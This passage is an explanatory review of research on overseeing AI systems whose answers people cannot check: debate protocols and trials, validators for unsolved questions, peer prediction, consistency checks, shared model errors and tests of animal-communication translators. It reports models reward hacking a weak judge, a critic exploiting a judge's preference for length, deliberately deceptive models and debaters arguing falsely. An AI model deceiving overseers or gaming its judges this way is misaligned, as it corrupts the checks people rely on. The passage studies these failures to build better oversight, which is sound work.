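Honest arguments were long too, and two that the researchers laid out had 20 to 30 claims before they were half finished. If each of 30 claims had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them were right. The judge therefore often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or if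 it would still hold with a few errors in it.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded to the problem with prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, Alice is rewarded according to how far off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction.

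In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks, Bob's figure is almost certainly off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing from her false argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, averaged over many questions, Bob can always do this with computing power comparable to Alice's. This holds only if Alice makes a few claims at a time, because the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims. For ten claims that factor exceeds a billion, so a real debate would use fewer claims at a time and more rounds than this example.

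An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in its parts have little effect on the conclusion. Otherwise, Bob could attack a correct argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. A proof with many essential steps is not very stable, so the protocol may reject it even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such steps to a proof checker like Lean.

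Their main theorem was wrong at first because an early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the mistake.

Those three and one of the original authors have since simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then gives Bob at least a 17/66 chance, or 26%, of exposing her, and checking ten raises it to about 95%.

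If Alice says instead that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn her statement, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him point out that her conclusion depends on every paper, and Alice loses immediately. She would lose for the same reason with the 1,000 ranges, and even if she were honest and had a correct proof with 1,000 essential steps.

This version works for each individual question, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. If the argument has five levels, each resembling the two-thirds majority, Bob catches a lie in roughly one debate out of 4⁵, or 1,024. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems if its only use of human judges is to ask them questions and accept their answers.

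### Trials with human judges

The theorems don't show how well people judge real debates, and the early trials gave mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates of one or two turns about long stories did not make judges significantly more accurate in 2022. In a 2023 trial, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. The debaters in that trial could see a text that the judge couldn't, so they had something definite to quote.

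Two newer trials compared AI debaters with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and it helped sceptics about as much as people with mainstream views. Among people with mainstream views, the single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

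The largest recent trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 people judge pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three short turns each.

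Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while in a separate group with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate, and the improvement was statistically significant. But only 92 people took part in the debate group, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Guessing would give 46, and with so few people, a 53 could have come from guessing too. Because the group started well below 50%, people changing answers at random could also explain some of its gain.

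The single adviser is also an easy baseline to beat, because it argued for the false statement half the time. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly without any debate, so participants would have done far better by copying its answers. Debate is meant for cases where people can't assume that the AI system is honest, but an accuracy of 57.6% would be too low to rely on in those cases too.

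Some ways of using the judgements gave more accurate results. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the sample. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

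### Training with a critic

Debate was originally a proposal for training, and Kenton and colleagues tested it as a training method. They trained a model from Google's Gemini family on competition-style math problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge, which never saw the correct answers, accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

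The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

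The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words per critique fixed this but left less room for complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

### Where there is no single error to point to

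All of these methods work best when a wrong answer contains a mistake that someone can isolate, as many wrong answers in mathematics and programming do. Marro and colleagues warn against using their method where this isn't so, such as in subjective evaluation. If an AI system says one poem is better than another, a critic can point out a clumsy line in the first, but a reader can agree that the line is clumsy and still prefer that poem.

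Long-range forecasts are difficult to check for another reason: their outcomes aren't known yet. Suppose an AI system predicts that a country's population will halve by 2100. A critic might find that the system used the wrong birth rate or made an arithmetic mistake, but a badly argued forecast can still come true. If the critic finds no mistake, no fact available today can show that the forecast is wrong.

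The third difficult case is a claim that something exists, with no example given. One counterexample can disprove a claim about every member of a group, but not a claim that at least one member has some property. To disprove an AI system's claim that some unnamed compound would cure a disease, a critic would have to rule out every possible compound. If the system names the compound, chemists can make it and doctors can test it.

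## Scoring answers without an answer key

A critic's objection is useful only if someone can confirm it. When nobody can, and nobody knows the correct answers, people can still try to estimate how often an AI system is right. Such an estimate could show which of two models to trust more, even if it couldn't settle any particular question. Researchers have tried to make these estimates using AI models that screen the answers, specialists who know only part of what a question requires, and measures of how well the answers fit together.

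### Screening answers to unsolved questions

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million. Simple rules removed questions that were less than two years old or had attracted little interest, AI models removed those that looked vague or easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500. One asks for the largest possible volume of a solid with flat faces and a total edge length of 1.

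To screen answers to these questions, Nie and colleagues built validators. A validator is a procedure, usually made of AI models, that approves or rejects an answer without access to the correct one. In theirs, a model first reads only the answer and guesses the question, because an answer that misses the point should lead to the wrong guess. Next it looks for factual, arithmetic and logical mistakes, and finally it judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The validator repeats each check several times and rejects the answer if any check fails even once.

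The approach relies on a gap between generating and validating, meaning a model may be able to judge an answer it could not have found. In tests on hard questions with known answers, OpenAI's model o3 answered about 20% correctly but correctly judged whether other models' answers were right 65% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the answers were wrong, so a validator that rejected every one would probably have scored above 65%.

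Nobody can measure a validator's mistakes on unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues used Humanity's Last Exam as a stand-in and hid its answer key from the validators. The key has many errors, so the results are approximate. Five AI models supplied 500 answers, 65 of them correct. When the researchers simply asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was right, it approved 445. Only 13% of the approved answers were correct, the same share as among all 500.

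The best validator used two models, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both had to approve an answer at every stage. It approved 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, so its precision was 40%. Those 16 were about 25% of the 65 correct answers, which is its recall. Counting rejections as well, 85.4% of its verdicts were right, but a validator that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time.

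Making a validator stricter did not reliably help. With o3 alone, going from three rounds of checks to five lowered precision from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%.

### Ranking models with a validator

A validator that misjudges many answers could still rank models correctly if its error rates were the same for every model. But suppose model A answers 15 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 10. The validator approves 80% of the correct answers from either model, but it approves 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's. It then approves 12 + 17 = 29 answers from A and 8 + 27 = 35 from B, so it ranks the weaker model higher.

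Something like this happened in Nie and colleagues' tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two smaller OpenAI models each came first under at least one of six validators. Simple validators were also biased. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The three-stage o3 validator largely removed this bias, and its ranking matched the true one. But the researchers knew which ranking to believe only because they had an answer key.

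*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, for which there was no answer key. Four AI judges decided which problems each model had solved. All four ranked GPT-6 Astra first, but they credited it with anywhere from 9 to 15 solved problems and disagreed about the order of the other models.

GPT-5.6-Sol, the judge that gave Astra 15, also comes from OpenAI. It marked 30 answers as solved, 22 of them from OpenAI's two models. Another judge, Qwen3.8-Max, marked 36 as solved, 14 of them from OpenAI's models. The verdicts alone can't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol favoured its own family or was the strictest judge, with OpenAI's models the only ones that often met its standard.

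### What people found when they checked

After testing their validators, Nie and colleagues applied one to AI answers to the 500 unsolved questions. At least one answer passed for 144 questions. Experts, including some of the original askers, checked 91 of these questions and accepted an answer to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator missed because it relied on models that weren't specialised in web search.

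Ten out of 91 is 11%, far below the 40% precision on the exam. Part of the difference comes from which answers people checked, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But even if all 53 unchecked questions had correct answers, the total would be 63 out of 144, or 44%.

A validator's precision also drops when fewer of the answers are right. On the exam, the best validator approved about 25% of the correct answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones. Suppose that on harder questions only 30 of 1,000 answers are correct. At those rates, the validator would approve about 7 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, for a precision of about 12%. A precision measured on questions people can answer will therefore often overstate precision on questions they can't.

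Nie and colleagues intended the validator only as a first filter, with volunteers on a public website checking the answers that passed. The volunteers' checking has gone slowly. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions, and its latest news was from August 2025. The site had added OpenAI's GPT-5, whose answers passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model's, but it listed none of them as human-verified. Experts may have rejected those answers, or nobody may have looked at them. On UQ's *DeepSeek R1* page, some of that model's approved answers are still labeled "Needs Human Verification".

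### Judging a solution by whether it helps

Researchers can test whether a solution is useful instead of asking a model for its opinion of it. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a proposed solution to a hard mathematics problem, then asked it to solve related problems with known answers. If the solution's method is sound, it should help the model solve them. The solution's score is how often the model gets them right.

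One of their problems is to count certain objects attached to a group of symmetries. The correct answer is 11,504, but one AI-written solution confuses these objects with another kind and gets 170. The related problem is to count the same kind of object for a different group. A model that copies the confusion will probably get that wrong too, so the flawed solution will get a low score.

Son and colleagues tested this on sets of nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. When the model GPT-OSS-120B judged the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time. Scoring the solutions by their usefulness raised this to 76.3%. Three other models also improved, by 2.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

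The method still needs experts to write and solve related problems. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each set. A solution could also use a sound method but contain a mistake that affects only the original problem, such as a slip in the final calculation. Reading it would still help with the related problems, so it could score well despite being wrong.

### Using specialists who can only rule answers out

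Sometimes a group of people know enough together to judge an answer, but no single person does. For example, a patient's symptoms might fit four diseases from different branches of medicine. A cardiologist may be sure that the heart isn't the cause without knowing what is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

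Each question has *K* options, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that person's option is correct. A "yes" gives them the answer, while a "no" rules out only one option, but they can still check whether the AI system chose that option.

Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *q* be how often it chose the option that a specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it can't have chosen that option. When it is wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. The chance of a match is then 1/(*K* − 1). This gives

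*q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore *A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

Suppose specialists rule out one of four options on each question, and the system chooses the excluded option 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. To check this on 1,000 questions, a system with 70% accuracy gets 300 wrong, and a third of those wrong choices match the excluded option, which is 100 questions, or 10%. Yin and colleagues write the formula in terms of how often the system *avoided* the excluded option, here 90%. Their formula, (*K* − 1) × 0.9 − (*K* − 2), becomes 3 × 0.9 − 2, which is also 70%.

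Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one, so the estimate needs more data. To match the reliability of *n* known answers, the researchers need *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that means about 386 exclusions for every 100 known answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it means 7,100. Yin and colleagues ran a test close to the second case, in which a model had to identify a company's industry from its financial report, choosing from 16 industries. The estimates from exclusions alone were very unstable.

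The results were better on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Three estimates of a model's accuracy, each based on 300 exclusions, averaged 92.7%, the same as its score on the full answer key. Combining exclusions with some known answers usually gave steadier estimates than either alone. However, Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists would make mistakes.

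Picking the specialist at random is essential. If specialists could choose which options to rule out, they might start with the most implausible ones. An AI system would rarely choose those, so *q* would be close to zero and the formula would put the system's accuracy near 100%, no matter how often it was wrong about the difficult options.

The method gives a score for the whole test but doesn't show which of the remaining answers are right. It also needs a list of options that includes the correct one. Doctors can often draw up such a list for a patient, but for many open research questions nobody could.

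### Who can predict whose answers

Other methods use no human knowledge of the subject. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, a technique economists developed for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn?

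The correct answer is 4. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, a distance of 8π, and each full turn covers 2π. The answer 3 seems obvious because the large circle's circumference is three times the small one's. The puzzle appeared in 1982 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

Suppose everyone in a room answers the puzzle and also guesses what somebody else will say. Alice knows the answer is 4, but she can see why people would say 3, so she guesses that the other person will say 3. Bob answers 3 and expects everyone else to say the same. Alice predicted Bob's answer but he didn't predict hers, which suggests she knows something he doesn't. A host who knows no geometry could notice this and rank Alice above Bob.

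But anyone can cheat under this rule. A person who answers 17 and guesses that Bob will say 3 also comes out ahead of Bob. Qiu and colleagues therefore have a separate AI model make the predictions instead of the participants, and this model can be much weaker than they are. It estimates how likely Bob is to give the answer he gave, then reads Alice's answer and estimates again. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If her answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, she gets log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, she gets log ½, or about −0.7.

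Under certain assumptions, a participant who expects the others to be honest can't raise their expected score by lying. The main one is that everyone, including the predicting model, starts with the same beliefs about how people's answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that a similar result holds approximately when those beliefs differ, if the group is large and varied enough.

These results concern honesty, and an honest answer can be wrong. If everyone believes that the circle turns three times, the method gives them no reason to give a different answer.

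In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a common measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers that had received high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model making the predictions was about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters restored less of the lost accuracy.

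Peer prediction worked best when the predicting model was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't work out the answer itself, so it has to rely on what it reads, and misleading answers make its predictions worse. With a predicting model of 7 billion parameters, scores for individual answers had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness. A model of that size did better as an ordinary judge, with a correlation of 0.24, higher than any peer prediction result in the same comparison.

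How closely average scores followed accuracy also depended on the subject. Across topics within each subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This limits the method's value, because people already have other ways to check much of mathematics and physics.

Participants can also defeat the method by deceiving in the same way. In an experiment with four participants, honest answers earned more than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but less when two or three were. With a weaker predicting model, honest answers still earned more when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

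### When answers contradict each other

People can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the right answer by asking related questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of opposite statements. For example, the first might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second that 61 is larger. Someone who couldn't compare the numbers, but knew that exactly one statement was true, could draw these conclusions from an AI system's verdicts:

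| Verdict on "smaller" | Verdict on "larger" | What the person can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | One verdict is wrong |
| False | False | One verdict is wrong |
| True | False | Both are right or both are wrong |
| False | True | Both are right or both are wrong |

If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Two consistent verdicts could both be right or both be wrong.

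Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used the same reasoning on harder questions. For example, if a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Anyone can see this without knowing how good the team is. GPT-4 often failed such checks. Its forecasts of sporting records did not always improve from year to year, although a record can never get worse.

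Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the program should give the same evaluation. It usually did, but in one case a player's estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. A beginner could see that at least one of the two evaluations was badly wrong, though even a grandmaster might not know which.

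Such checks depend on some human knowledge. The chess test works because people know the rules treat both boards alike. In another test, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions and found that it was sometimes more likely to grant bail when a suspect had more crimes on record. People object to that because they already agree a longer criminal record shouldn't help. If people don't know how the answers to two questions should be related, they can't use one to test the other.

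A system that passes many consistency checks is somewhat more likely to be right, if a wrong system would have failed some of them. Training can weaken that evidence. If developers reward a model for never contradicting itself, it can learn to reject "smaller" whenever it accepts "larger", and would then pass every check on this pair even when it was wrong about which number is larger.

### Errors that models share

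Comparing several models may reveal that one is consistently wrong, but only if the others don't make the same mistake. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. In 10 pairs, both models accept the false statement. In six of those, they also accept the true one, which reveals the shared error. In the other four, they reject the true one, and the result looks exactly like two models agreeing on the truth.

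How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the rate rises to 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or about 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation between models of the same family when they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. For models from different families, the average was 0.26, which would lower the rate only to about 3.3%.

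Pairing models from different families made little difference. With one way of reading the verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

Using more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though nobody would know which model that was without an answer key.

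Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

Even unanimous agreement can be hard to interpret. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions from a large benchmark that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and on one question all 37 models chose the same wrong option. The models may have shared a misconception, or the answer key may have been wrong, as it often is in Humanity's Last Exam. Someone would have to work through the question to find out.

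People with limited time could check the most suspicious-looking claims first. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given one true claim and one false claim of a kind it had trained on, it ranked the false one as more suspicious about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower figure is the better guide to claims that nobody can check, because there are no known answers of that kind to train on.

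## Testing a translation when nobody knows the source language

Suppose an AI system translates a sperm whale's clicks as "Let's dive soon." People can read the translation but not the original, because nobody understands the clicks and no earlier translations exist for comparison. With an unsolved mathematics question, people can at least read the question.

### Fluent English proves little

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, use a human language to demonstrate the problem. They print a passage in Santali, a language spoken mainly in eastern India, next to three English versions. One describes a sacred text of the Sarna faith and gives the number of believers in the 2011 census. Another is about a railway line built in the city of Patna in 1862. The third is about Indigenous children growing up among wild animals. Only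 one is a real translation, and a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which. Looking up the facts wouldn't settle it either, because Patna may well have such a railway even if the Santali passage is about something else.

AI judges can be fooled in the same way. Paradise and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, translate Wikipedia articles into English from languages with little text online. A judge that saw only the translations gave more than 94% of each model's work at least 90 points out of 100, and it scored GPT-4o-mini higher overall. But many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations did very badly when a judge compared them with the English versions of the same articles.

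### Shuffling the turns

Paradise and colleagues propose a test based on the order of turns in a conversation, where a turn is whatever one animal says before another replies. They give the translator one turn at a time, because a translator that sees the whole conversation can make up a coherent story. If it invents each turn separately, the invented turns would fit together in the order the animals spoke only by chance.

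An AI judge then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the order that reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the true order. A completely made-up translation should score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

A conversation of *k* turns has *k*! possible orders, of which *k*! − 1 are wrong. For each wrong order π, let ρ(π) be 1 if the judge prefers it to the true order and 0 if not. Then

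score = 1 − (sum of ρ(π) over all wrong orders) / (*k*! − 1).

This three-turn example is adapted from an imaginary dialogue in the paper. In turn 1, a young whale suggests a dive. In turn 2, its mother answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago. In turn 3, the young whale objects that it was fifty. Three turns can be arranged in 3! = 6 orders, and five of them are wrong. A sensible judge might decide as follows.

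| Shuffled order | How it reads | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | The objection comes before the number it corrects | True order |
| 2, 1, 3 | "It was fifty" seems to answer the suggestion to dive | True order |
| 2, 3, 1 | They argue about the time, then the young whale suggests a dive | Shuffled order |
| 3, 1, 2 | The conversation opens with an objection to nothing | True order |
| 3, 2, 1 | The conversation opens with an objection to nothing | True order |

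The score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The translation lost 0.2 although nothing was wrong with it, because the order 2, 3, 1 also makes sense.

One conversation is weak evidence, because if a translator invented all three turns and the judge ranked the six orders consistently, the true order would still come first by luck one time in six. The chance of this happening in ten conversations in a row would be one in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million.

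### Trials on human and invented languages

Nobody can check the test on whales, so Paradise and colleagues checked it on languages that people can translate. They chose ten languages with small Wikipedias and ten articles from each that also exist in English. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the first six paragraphs of each article one paragraph at a time.

GPT-5 judged which of two paragraph orders was the true one. On ordinary English articles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5, so the test would hardly have worked with older models. Six paragraphs have 719 wrong orders, and for each article the researchers compared the true order with ten of these, chosen at random. They ran every comparison twice, swapping which order came first, because some models tend to pick the first option.

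They then compared the shuffle scores with ordinary scores, for which GPT-4 rated each translation against the English article. The correlation was 0.54 across all 1,500 translations, 0.86 when they averaged the scores by language, and 0.96 when they averaged them by translator.

Averaging removes much of the noise, some of which comes from English articles that aren't direct translations of their counterparts. The 0.96 still makes the shuffle score look slightly better than it is, because models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 are easy to rank. Someone with a single whale conversation has nothing to average, so the 0.54 applies, and the shuffle score is only a rough guide.

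Whale communication probably differs from English much more than any human language does. To imitate that gap, the researchers had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens. In one, the speakers are swarms of up to 64 stone shards that converse through tremors, and a sentence is a chord spread out in space. In this test, the correlation was 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages.

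However, the translators received a detailed description of each alien language and culture, at least 67,000 characters long, and nobody has anything like that for whales. GPT-5 also invented the languages, wrote the correct translations and compared the true order with the shuffled ones. This may have made the true order easier for it to identify, because the conversations followed patterns that GPT-5 tends to produce.

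### What a good score leaves open

Some correct translations can't score well. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation would score about 0.5, because the turns make as much sense in any order. A low score could mean that the translator is bad or that the animals have little to say.

A bad translator can also score well. If every turn began with a number and the numbers went up, a translator that got only the numbers right could earn a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone reading the output would notice this. A consistent substitution would be harder to notice. If the young whale suggested feeding and the translator always wrote "dive" for "feed", the mother's reply would still fit, the order would still make sense, and the English would look normal.

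Using the test in training, which Paradise and colleagues suggest, could make this worse. If whales happened to open conversations with louder clicks, a translator could learn to write "Hello" whenever the clicks were loud. Its score would rise even if the clicks meant something else.

The researchers also have to know where each turn ends and which animal produced it, and each turn has to be translatable by itself.

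### Playing calls back to the animals

Biologists often test what a call means with a playback experiment, in which they play sounds to animals and watch how the animals react. If a translator renders a whale call as a warning about killer whales, researchers can play it when no killer whales are around. They would also play a call with a supposedly harmless meaning for comparison, since whales may react to any unexpected sound.

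Watching the animals is easier on them than experimenting but rules out fewer explanations. If whales often dive after a call that the translator renders as "Let's dive," the translation may be right, or the whales may both call and dive because they are rested. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), a commentary on attempts to talk to animals, warns that AI systems are prone to finding such spurious correlations. It therefore calls for controlled experiments that measure the animals' response, though it acknowledges that these are difficult.

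Playback can harm animals, as examples collected by Paradise and colleagues show. Male sperm whales that heard killer whale sounds broke off dives for food or rest and gathered together. Toadfish called less and had higher levels of a stress hormone when they heard dolphins. Song sparrows exposed to predator sounds over a long period produced about 40% fewer young. Playback can also create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. When researchers played friendly calls to marmosets every day, the groups became friendlier for a while.

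Yet these reactions also make playback informative. A sperm whale that stops feeding when it hears killer whales is treating the sound as a threat, which a shuffle score cannot show.

The best method depends partly on how much animals have to say. The Doctor Dolittle commentary argues that animals communicate in a restricted set of contexts, such as alarm and courtship. If that is true of whales, their exchanges may resemble the cows', and the shuffle test will reveal little, but playback will work well because alarm calls have visible effects. If whales hold long conversations, the shuffle test will reveal more, but playback will be harder because it isn't clear what a whale should do on hearing "It was fifty breaths."

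The commentary also points out that AI systems can already generate new animal sounds, but people can hardly tell in what context an animal would use them. People will always be biased by their own umwelt, the world as their senses present it.

Paradise and colleagues use a mathematical argument to defend relying on recordings. They assume, generously for playback, that each experiment provides one full bit of information about which translator is best. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, a quarter of the budget for *n* experiments buys 600*n* recordings. They prove that, if *n* is large, the translator that does best on those recordings will almost certainly have an average loss within about 0.05 of that of the translator the experiments would find. The loss measures how implausible the translations are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

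As long as nobody can translate whale communication even roughly, a difference of 0.05 hardly matters. But the result depends on the loss measuring what people care about. If the loss comes from the shuffle test, a translator that always confuses feeding with diving could have a very low loss. Paradise and colleagues also accept that experiments may be particularly useful for situations the recordings don't cover.

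### When recordings could be enough

Recordings can expose a consistent translation mistake if the language is rich enough. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) prove this for two simplified models of language. They define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. If English has no words for something, such as what a whale perceives by sonar, the mermaid might write "(something about echolocation)".

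Their first model works like a puzzle, which they illustrate with Welsh. Someone who knows no Welsh has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so it is "shark". Sharks also eat *eog*, so that is "salmon", and *bennog* must be "herring".

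The puzzle has a solution because the facts form a pattern that fits in only one way. In the general version, English has *n* concepts, the other language has *r* of them, and each concept has *d* connections on average. The two languages agree about the connections to a degree α, from 0 for no relation to 1 for full agreement. After *m* sentences, the error rate is at most proportional to

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

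The second term shrinks as people collect more sentences, but the first doesn't. Even with unlimited recordings, a translator could confuse two concepts whose connections look alike. If α is half as large, the language needs four times as many connections per concept to keep the first term the same. A language with more connections per concept can therefore be translated even if it has less in common with the target language.

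The second model relies on sentences that make no sense in either language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow," and assumes nothing about grammar. A wrong translator will sooner or later produce one of these. Suppose a tenth of all possible sentences are nonsense, and a translator gives a random wrong translation for 5% of sentences. Each recorded sentence then has a 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, chance of exposing it. The chance that it goes undetected through 5,000 sentences is 0.995⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 77 billion. Even among a million such translators, probably none would go undetected.

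A million candidates is very few, though, since about 20 bits can identify one. The number of sentences needed grows in proportion to the number of bits, so a translator that takes a million bits to describe would need about 50,000 times as many sentences. The language must also contain that many different sentences. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that translation can work if the language is complex, the translator is simple by comparison and the two languages have something in common. They also assume that a correct translator is among the candidates and that someone can judge which English sentences are plausible.

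They tested the theory only on artificial data, in one case a language with nine concepts, and don't present either model as an accurate picture of natural language. The second model also distributes nonsense at random. Real mistakes may not be random, and swapping "feed" and "dive", for example, might produce very little nonsense to catch.

### Turning a neural network's activity into text

Researchers face a similar problem when they study the inner workings of AI models. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it represents at each point. Several new tools translate these into English, but nobody can read the numbers directly to check the translation.

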